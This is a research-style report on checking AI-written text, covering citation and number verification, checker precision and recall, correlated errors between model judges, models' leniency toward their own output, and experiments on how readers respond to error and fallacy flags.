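A citation needs two checks, one that the source exists and another that it supports the claim. A lookup can handle the first. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) mentions a US court case in which eight of nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious, which a lookup should have revealed. Checking support is harder. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) says an automated tool matched all 24 papers in its own bibliography to real records and reported no errors, but warns that this doesn't establish that the papers support the claims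 beside them.

Numbers can be wrong in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines research papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. Annotators checked 211 reported results against the agents' files and found that 53 lacked proper support. In 47 of those, the number appeared in the files but described something else, such as a different experiment or a standard deviation instead of a mean. Step 2 of the memo would be this kind of error if, according to the trial report, researchers had screened 400 people before enrolling 40.

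Searching the files for the number is a poor check because it accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the three best-matching entries for each number, it recognised 95% of the properly supported ones but still accepted 19 of the 53 others (36%).

### "Unverified" and "false"

A search can also miss evidence for a true claim. In tests on scientific claims, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* attributes most retrieval failures to claims that use a synonym for the source's term. A search for "blood test" could miss a trial report that uses only the test's chemical name. Even when a search finds pages, they may not contain enough evidence to judge the claim. Niwa and colleagues' annotators found too little evidence to judge 29% of 1,913 claims, although they had an average of 9.4 pages per claim and only two claims had no pages.

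A developer has to decide whether to flag such claims. The invented counts below are for 100 claims, of which 20 are false.

| Verdict | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 10 | 2 |
| Not enough evidence | 6 | 18 |
| Supported | 4 | 60 |

In this example, a checker that flags only contradicted claims has a recall of 50%, a false-positive rate of 2.5% and a precision of 83%. If it also flags claims without enough evidence, recall rises to 80%, but the false-positive rate rises to 25% and precision falls to 44%. Recall rises because the checker can now catch claims such as a trial that an AI system has just invented, which no published source contradicts. The false-positive rate rises because the search may also find no evidence for a true but obscure claim.

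Separate marks for false and unverified claims would avoid forcing this choice. The manager can correct the memo if a claim is marked "False: the report gives 40 patients." The mark "Unverified: no source found" describes only the result of a search, which gives the manager a reason to open the trial report.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues show that a reader who takes "not certified" to mean "false" can be wrong more often than right. Their checker, which does not use a language model, certifies a number only if the words around it match the label on a result in the files and nearby wrong values do not match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were properly supported, but so were an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another.

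### Accuracy on AI-written text

The table gives separate error rates for claims the evidence supports and claims it doesn't. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore, a commercial system that combines three models they do not name. Each claim came with a source text, so the system didn't have to search. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compares the other checkers, which searched the web to check sentences from long AI research reports.

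| Test set | Checker | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | GauntletScore | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| ClaimVerify | GauntletScore | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| FactCheck-GPT | GauntletScore | 27.1% | 11.1% |
| ExpertQA | GauntletScore | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench | SAFE with GPT-4.1 | 59.4% | about 20% |
| DeepFact-Bench | GPT Researcher with GPT-4.1 | 1.1% | about 78% |
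| DeepFact-Bench | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 11.8% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Bench | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 8.1% | about 20% |

The approximate figures follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues published.

GauntletScore's makers report that the average of its two success rates was 79.5% across the benchmark's 11 datasets. This is level with the best published system, so its errors are probably typical of good checkers in late 2026. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems all score about 60% on this measure, where guessing would give 50%. Some of their apparent errors may be due to wrong labels in the dataset. When experts re-examined cases where DeepFact-Eval's verdict differed from ExpertQA's label, they often agreed with the verdict.

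One of GauntletScore's rules, which could be used for step 2, compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. A source can give the same figure in another form, such as two groups of 20 patients instead of 40, but Hobbs and Hinson don't report whether this caused the wrong rejections.

On DeepFact-Bench, SAFE rejected more than half of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers like SAFE judge short search snippets and often default to "unsupported" when retrieval fails. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. When both systems used GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval rejected far fewer supported claims than SAFE and accepted only slightly more unsupported ones. GPT Researcher made the opposite error from SAFE, accepting claims when its sources were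 merely on the same topic.

DeepFact-Eval's lead should be treated with some caution. Specialists with PhD-level training, working alone, got only 60.8% of hidden test claims right. Huang and colleagues then had them review AI agents' verdicts over three rounds, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour it. It is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or over $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

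In an October 2026 test, Niwa and colleagues gave models Japanese questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media. Each score is the average F1 across the three verdicts. GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 without supplied evidence, 0.70 with excerpts from up to ten web pages, and 0.77 with only the deciding passage. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60, 0.71 and 0.75 in the same three conditions. Both models did better with evidence, but they still made many errors when given the right passage.

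The models also did worse on the most important claims, those that directly answered the question. With a long extract from the right page, Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of these claims and 77% of supplementary ones. GPT-5.1's gap was smaller, 71% against 75%, and could be due to chance.

Because checkers make errors so often, two of them can disagree widely about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search feature. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a general language model flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both.

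### Marks in deployed products

Google's Gemini chatbot has a "double-check" feature that compares its answers with Google Search results. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, an undated help page, green highlighting means the search found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange means it found content likely to be different, or no relevant content.

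Orange therefore covers both "contradicted" and one form of "not enough evidence". Step 2 could turn orange because Google found the trial report or because it found nothing, and the manager would have to click the highlight to find out which.

Text has no highlight if there was not enough information to evaluate it or if it was not meant to convey a fact. Step 4 would probably stay unmarked for the second reason. The feature also skips some content, such as code and certain tables, so unmarked text has not passed a check. A green highlight is the closest to a pass, but it shows only that similar content exists on the web, which would be true of the misprinted 400.

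When it isn't running a benchmark, GauntletScore searches the web and public records and produces a separate report. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the report gives each claim a verdict level, such as "Confirmed" or "Leans true", with a short reason and the passages the verdict is based on. It lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them because the system treats them as outside its task, so a missing score doesn't mean the system found the statement correct. The benchmark did not test these reports or the search behind them.

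### Arguments made of true facts

Suppose someone corrects step 2 to 40 patients. A fact checker could then correctly pass the cardiologist's recommendation, the size of the trial and the 90% detection rate, but the conclusion in step 3 would still not follow.

A fact checker might catch that conclusion if the trial report states the chance of disease after a positive result. Otherwise, finding the error requires checking the inference itself, which is why ReasonDiag combines the two kinds of check.

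Omissions are harder to detect. If the test had missed half the cases in a second trial of 2,000 patients, and the memo left that trial out, every sentence about the small trial could be true and the manager could still think far too highly of the test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of these methods, because the false impression comes from what readers infer beyond the stated premises.

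Human fact-checkers can give a verdict on such text. The scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes "half true", for a statement that is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. A checker with three verdicts has no equivalent. To find the second trial, it would have to search for evidence about whether the hospital should adopt the test, but the extraction step discarded that question because the recommendation was not a factual claim.

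## How many flags are right and which errors escape

The rarer errors are in a text, the more likely a flag is to be a false alarm. The same checker's flags can therefore be mostly right on one set of documents and mostly wrong on another.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 arguments, 100 of them fallacious, and a checker flags 80% of the fallacies. It raises 80 correct flags, and any false alarms come from the 900 sound arguments. Singh and colleagues found that one classifier's false-positive rate was 16.6% on a dataset's ordinary "none" class and 58.9% on sound arguments constructed to use a fallacy's scheme.

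At a false-positive rate of 16.6%, the checker raises about 149 false alarms alongside 80 correct flags, so its precision is 80 / (80 + 149), or 35%. At 58.9%, it raises about 530 false alarms and its precision falls to 13%. The recall and base rate are assumed, so neither result predicts how a checker would do in use.

For a base rate b, a recall r and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is

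precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

The table keeps recall at 80% and varies the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision at a false-positive rate of 16.6% | Precision at 58.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 35% | 13% |
| 42% | 78% | 50% |

The last base rate was measured in *Hard2Verify* (2025), for which Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The graders marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong, including every step that relied on an earlier mistake. Errors are probably much rarer when a current model writes a routine memo. A checker with high precision on hard proofs can therefore have low precision on easy text, and its precision will fall further as the writing models improve.

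If 10% of the items checked contain an error and the checker flags 80% of those, more than half its flags are right only if it wrongly flags fewer than 8.9% of the sound items. For nine in ten flags to be right, that rate has to be below 1%.

A checker can also get high precision by flagging very little. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers passed nearly every step. The scores they published for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Roughly 85% of its flags would still be right.

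### False alarms in long traces

A checker with a low false-positive rate per step can still raise false alarms in most long reasoning traces. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, about 87% of traces with 100 sound steps would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^100). Halving the rate to 1% only lowers this share to 63%, and getting the share below 10% requires a rate of about 0.1% per step.

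Errors often cluster, because a checker that misjudges one premise may also flag the steps that depend on it, as ReasonDiag did. The average is still two false alarms per 100 sound steps, but more traces have none than if the errors were independent, and the rest have many.

Judging several steps at once can make each verdict worse, though it would reduce the number of verdicts. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which checkers read a window of up to eight steps. With the longest window, two checkers rejected all of the nearly 100 sound items and still accepted a few faulty ones, so they did slightly worse than a rule that rejects everything.

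### When a flag is worth showing

Whether a precision of 35% is good enough depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a step is wrong, B the benefit of catching an error and C the cost of a false alarm. Showing the flag gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a false alarm wastes 5 minutes of the hospital manager's time and a caught error saves 45 minutes of repairs. The checker should flag any step with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, since 5 / (5 + 45) = 10%. If a false alarm wasted as much time as a caught error saved, the threshold would be 50%.

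The rule also applies to a checker's flags as a group. Flags with a precision of 35% are worth showing if the benefit of catching a fallacy is more than about 1.9 times the harm of a false alarm. At 13%, the benefit has to be about 6.6 times the harm. A group with acceptable average precision can still include very weak flags, so a developer should drop those that individually fall below the threshold.

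Many checkers output scores that look like probabilities but aren't. A score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of error only if about 70% of the steps with that score turn out to be wrong. Developers have to test this on text similar to what the checker will be used on, because the result changes with the base rate of errors.

### Precision first or recall first

OpenAI's code reviewer, which comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), is designed to favor precision over recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy. The team therefore accepted "modestly reduced recall" to keep developers' trust.

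Trębacz and colleagues' version of the threshold rule separates out the burden of checking a comment, which falls on a developer whether or not the comment is right. With V for that burden, and C now covering only the further damage from a false alarm, the threshold becomes (C + V) / (B + C). If the manager's 5 minutes are all checking time, V is 5 and C is 0, so the threshold is 5 / 45, or 11%. Once checking is as much of a burden as the error would be, no flag is worth showing. They give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

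They published these usage figures in December 2025:

- In October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It also reviews every pull request inside OpenAI.
- It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the cloud.
- Authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The share is 46% for comments on Codex-written pull requests and 53% for those on human-written ones.
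- More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive.

These are a company's figures about its own product. The 52.7% figure is not the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, particularly as Codex often helps with the change. None of the figures measures recall, which would require knowing how many bugs the code contained.

Even a single comment can be hard to judge. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that experienced engineers struggled to grade comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz also recalls dismissing a comment as wrong and learning only after an hour's work that it was right.

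Tools for diagnosing reasoning traces, such as ReasonDiag, prioritize recall because a user who doesn't find the error among the flags has to search the rest of the text. Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of 100 steps is wrong. The engineer checks the flagged steps first and reads the rest only if the error is not among them. The rates in the table are invented.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Steps read on average |
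|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision first | 50% | 1% | 34% | 51 |
| Recall first | 90% | 10% | 8% | 20 |

The recall-first checker saves the engineer far more reading, although more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. On a trace with no errors, it would raise ten false alarms, while the other checker would raise one.

Putting precision first makes sense for a checker that runs unasked on large amounts of mostly sound text, especially if tests or colleagues may catch what it misses. Recall should come first when someone already has reason to suspect an error, or when one missed error would do far more harm than the time lost to false alarms. It should also come first for the hospital memo if the purchase is expensive, because a checker can raise only a few false alarms on a four-step memo.

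Trębacz and colleagues can instruct their checker to report either only critical and certain problems or as many as possible, so a developer doesn't have to build two separate checkers. OpenAI prefers over-sensitive checks when it trains its models to write code, where no developer has to read the flags.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker seems an obvious way to catch more errors. If two checkers each miss 20% of the fallacies, and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they fail on the same items, they jointly miss 20% and the second has caught nothing new. In general, for a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the misses,

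joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, the two checkers jointly miss 12%.

The second checker also raises false alarms of its own. The next table covers the same 1,000 arguments, assuming that each checker has 80% recall and a 16.6% false-positive rate, and that their false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Fallacies flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
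| One checker alone | 80 | 149 | 35% |
| Flag if either objects, misses independent | 96 | 274 | 26% |
| Flag if either objects, misses identical | 80 | 274 | 23% |
| Flag only if both object, misses independent | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Flag only if both object, misses identical | 80 | 25 | 76% |

A second checker that misses the same errors as the first is the worst case for catching more errors, because it gives the reader 125 extra false alarms and no extra fallacies. Requiring both checkers to raise a flag is a good way to remove false alarms, but it misses every error that either checker misses.

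Adding checkers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this mathematically by giving each error its own chance of getting past any one checker in a family. If that chance is 20% for every error, five checkers together miss only 0.03% of errors. But if one error in five always gets through and the others never do, a single checker misses 20% of errors and adding more doesn't reduce that.

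### How alike models' mistakes are

Most measurements of shared errors between models come from multiple-choice questions, where researchers can see whether two models pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

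*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that got a legal question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

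These percentages describe what two models answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so none of them is a joint miss rate. They still matter for checking because a checker that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on checking more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers were right or wrong, without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged by comparing the two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions and subtracting the agreement expected given their accuracy alone.

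Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate. The correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which earns a model higher marks and may also make it more similar to a good judge.

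In a separate comparison of 130 models, the models' mistakes became more alike as their accuracy rose. Because these findings are correlations and the judges date from 2024, the results do not prove that similarity makes judges more lenient or that the trend has continued.

Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. This is still more overlap than independent checkers with few errors would have. Two that each err at random on 15% of items would share only about 8% of their combined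 errors.

These three models may overlap so little partly because they differ in strictness. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests citation checkers, found that models with a similar tendency to flag made correlated errors, so combining them added little independent evidence.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%.

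The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, scored no higher alone than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. The study is a single-author preprint and its same-model records lack the raw output, so the exact percentages need confirmation.

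### Models that check their own reasoning

A writer and a checker are most likely to share errors when they are the same model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 open models solve problems and judge solutions. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

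Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking adds little to newer reasoning models because these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains from checking were larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

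A model that accepts its own errors might be lenient toward all answers or especially toward its own. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. Each then judged wrong answers from all six models, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors as for other models' errors. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70 to 90% of its own.

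The position of the text in a conversation also affects how well a model judges it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate its correctness. When the code appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, working code outscored failing code 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated code from its own previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one response. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the effect.

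Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training corrected errors in their own answers 64.5% less often than the same errors in the user's message. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of a user's errors would correct about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so these models could often recognise the error but did not act on it.

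Checking in a fresh conversation removes the leniency that comes from the text's position, but it does not supply knowledge that the model lacks. The models could recognise most of the errors Tsui inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and showed them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. Jin and colleagues found the same limit. Their models already checked in a fresh session, and when asked to solve the problem again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

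OpenAI's code reviewer is the same underlying model as the Codex agent whose code it checks. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on human-written and Codex-written code, though it found more of the known bugs in the human-written code. They suggest that Codex's code may be harder to check. A blind spot shared by the reviewer and the agent would produce the same pattern, and the test results don't show which explanation is correct. The test used only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not reveal errors that every version of the reviewer misses.

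If a model wrote step 3 of the hospital memo because it treats the detection rate as a patient's chance of disease, it will probably accept that step in any conversation. Jin and colleagues had some success with a more specific check. They had the model name one visible detail that would decide between its answer and an alternative, then look for that detail in a fresh session without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The equivalent for the memo is to calculate how many of 1,000 patients would test positive and how many of those would be ill, which exposes the error even if the model would still accept the original sentence.

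## How readers use flagged reasoning

A correct flag doesn't help a reader who draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the hospital memo, the manager should reject the 90% chance of disease in step 3 but keep the cardiologist's recommendation in step 1, even if a checker has flagged both. The direct evidence on whether readers draw the right conclusions comes mostly from experiments on AI-written code and answers to questions. The evidence on how to explain a flag and who should issue it comes from studies of warnings on social media posts.

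### Doubt and discernment

Discernment is the share of correct items that readers accept minus the share of incorrect items they accept. If managers accept 90% of the sound steps in AI-written memos and 60% of the faulty ones, their discernment is 30 points. A banner warning that AI makes mistakes might lower those figures to 70% and 40%. The managers would be more sceptical, but their discernment would still be 30 points.

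Flags on individual steps can do better, depending on the checker. Suppose a flag lowers acceptance of a step by w points, whether or not the flag is right. If the checker has recall r and false-positive rate f, acceptance falls by w × r for faulty steps and by w × f for sound ones. Leaving aside any effect on unflagged steps,

change in discernment = w × (r − f).

If w is 30 points and recall is 80%, discernment rises by 19 points at a false-positive rate of 16.6% and by 6 points at 58.9%. Singh and colleagues measured both rates for one classifier, the first on ordinary comments and the second on sound arguments that share a fallacy's scheme. The readers in this calculation follow the flags without using their own judgement, and they improve because the checker does better than chance.

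Readers who can recognise a false alarm will gain more from flags. If a correct flag lowers acceptance by 30 points but a false alarm lowers it by only 10, the gain at the higher false-positive rate is 0.80 × 30 − 0.589 × 10, or about 18 points. An experiment can detect this skill only if some of its flags are wrong, because otherwise readers who follow every flag score the same as readers who check each one.

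### Critiques of AI-written code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) comes close to a direct test of error flags. It studies CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained from the GPT-4 family, as a reviewer of ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT quotes a passage and comments on what is wrong with it, so each comment is an error flag with a reason. In one example, ChatGPT's code was meant to open files only from a folder called "safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT's comment was that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

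The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Some wrote their critiques from scratch, while others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unaided reviewers, leaving out fewer clear and severe problems. They also reported more invented bugs and nitpicks, though fewer than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but still kept some of its false alarms. They caught bugs about as well as CriticGPT alone, so they helped mainly by removing bad comments rather than by finding bugs it had missed.

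This experiment can't provide a discernment score because all the code contained a bug that a contractor had planted or found earlier, so reviewers never had the chance to accept a flawless program. The result is also from 2024 and comes from short pieces of code and a model that newer ones have since overtaken, so the balance between useful and invented comments may have changed.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

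The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped people see errors. CriticGPT had already flagged the answers in the first group, so they may have contained more errors. The 24% also means that about three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports did not lead to a much lower rating, even though the contractor saw the critique.

### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

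Marks on a text can also make readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, a language model highlights the facts its answer takes from the question, using matching colours in both. The highlights mark supporting facts, not errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 63 students, who judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. The answers came from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and half were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all with the highlights removed, and had at most two minutes for each.

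Accuracy on correct answers rose from 78.8% to 84.5% with highlights, but on incorrect answers it fell from 72.2% to 54.8%. Put in terms of acceptance, this is a loss of discernment:

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.8% | 27.8% | 51.0 points | 62 seconds |
| Highlighted | 84.5% | 45.2% | 39.3 points | 47 seconds |

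The highlights saved the students about a quarter of their time, perhaps partly because the students checked less. A highlight on "90%" in step 3 of the memo would correctly show that the figure came from the trial report, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a sign that the memo had drawn the right conclusion from that figure.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the highlights would still improve overall accuracy on real datasets, where models are right far more than half the time. The figures in the table support this when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct. Readers would judge about 815 answers correctly with highlights and 782 without, but they would accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For a hospital purchase, the harm from accepting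 17 more wrong answers could easily outweigh the time saved.

The sample was small, and scores varied a lot. If the published spreads are across students and the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain the rise on correct answers but is less likely to explain the fall on wrong ones.

### Contradictions and signs of doubt

Some AI answers contain visible signs that they are wrong, which give a rough idea of what a flag could draw attention to. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 experiment in which 308 Americans answered yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answers were lightly edited answers from GPT-4o. Each participant saw eight, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

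| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly, so wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than right ones. The differences between rows are more informative than the values. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a good error flag should do.

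Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began by claiming that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, 73.2% of those with no explanation, and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious than they were when there was no explanation.

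These contradictions arose by chance, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in some other way. None of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation, so it remains possible that people would have been just as suspicious of a correct answer if its explanation contradicted itself. In that case, contradictions would lower trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

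Even with a contradiction in front of them, participants accepted about seven in ten of these wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but they did not test this. Highlighting the two population figures would point readers to the evidence they need. They would then need only simple arithmetic to see that 213 million is about half of 430 million.

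Other systems highlight the parts of an answer that the model is unsure of, or add phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". Kim and colleagues reviewed experiments on both methods and concluded that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on AI appropriately and others do not. These marks differ from error flags because they miss errors that the model is confident about, as it might be about the 90% in step 3.

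### Fallacy flags in use

Searches of preprints found no experiment that put fallacy flags on AI-written arguments and measured whether readers became better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. One may have been published without a preprint, but for now the evidence on fallacy flags comes from studies of human writing and of related questions.

The most similar tool is Iffy-Or-Not, a browser extension that highlights five types of fallacy in online posts and provides search queries and questions about the text. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) had 18 people each read two Reddit posts, one with the extension and one without. They had to find the two most dubious passages in each post and write a note on each passage for future readers.

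With the extension, participants started an average of 4.1 searches, compared with 2.9 without it, and they looked at more of the results. Both differences were statistically significant. The extension's suggested queries may have caused more of this increase in looking for evidence than its fallacy flags did. On average, each participant clicked or hovered on the AI's highlights only 1.4 times, and participants liked the highlights least of the three features.

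They also treated a highlight as a general sign that something might be wrong, and few looked at the explanation of the specific fallacy. Several had learned the fallacies during the introduction and saw no need to read about them again, while others found the explanations too technical or repetitive. If readers of AI-written memos behave the same way, "appeal to authority" and "hasty generalisation" would have much the same effect on them, and a flag with the wrong name would do little extra harm. But readers would also learn little from the name about what to check.

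Lim and colleagues told participants that the extension's language model identified fallacies with 84% accuracy. They had calculated that figure after removing the test items marked "Nothing", so it is a poor guide to how often the extension highlights sound text. The study did not measure discernment, so, like the interviews about ReasonDiag, it shows how people used a tool and what they thought of it, but not whether their judgements improved.

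*Skeptik* (2025) describes another fallacy-flagging tool, this one for news articles. One of the five experts who evaluated it warned that its interventions might annoy readers, deepen their scepticism or lead them to dismiss the tool. The concern is reasonable, but an expert's prediction is weak evidence of how ordinary readers would react.

*Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) describes an older experiment that put a warning about reasoning on a computer's output. It examined whether people mistake correlation for causation when a computer answers their question with a claim and a scatterplot. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the scatterplot implied causation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average was 1.60 when the output contained a claim, plot and description, and 1.02 when it also included a warning. People who saw the warning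 agreed less, but on average they still agreed that the scatterplot implied causation.

The warning did not clearly make people more alert to bad reasoning in general, since the number who noticed any reasoning flaw in the system did not differ significantly between versions. Of the 97 participants who noticed one, most complained of nonsensical answers, and only 15.5% mentioned that the system confused correlation with causation.

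Readers' judgements of fallacies can also depend on who they think wrote the text. For *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 Americans judged texts with and without fallacies in January 2026. Everyone saw the same texts, but the labels attributed them to a human, an AI or both, or gave no source. The paper reports that these labels biased people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements. A test of fallacy flags on AI text would therefore need to give every reader the same author label, because a flag such as "AI-written argument: possible fallacy" could sway readers through the author label as well as the fallacy warning.

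### Reasons and evidence beside a flag

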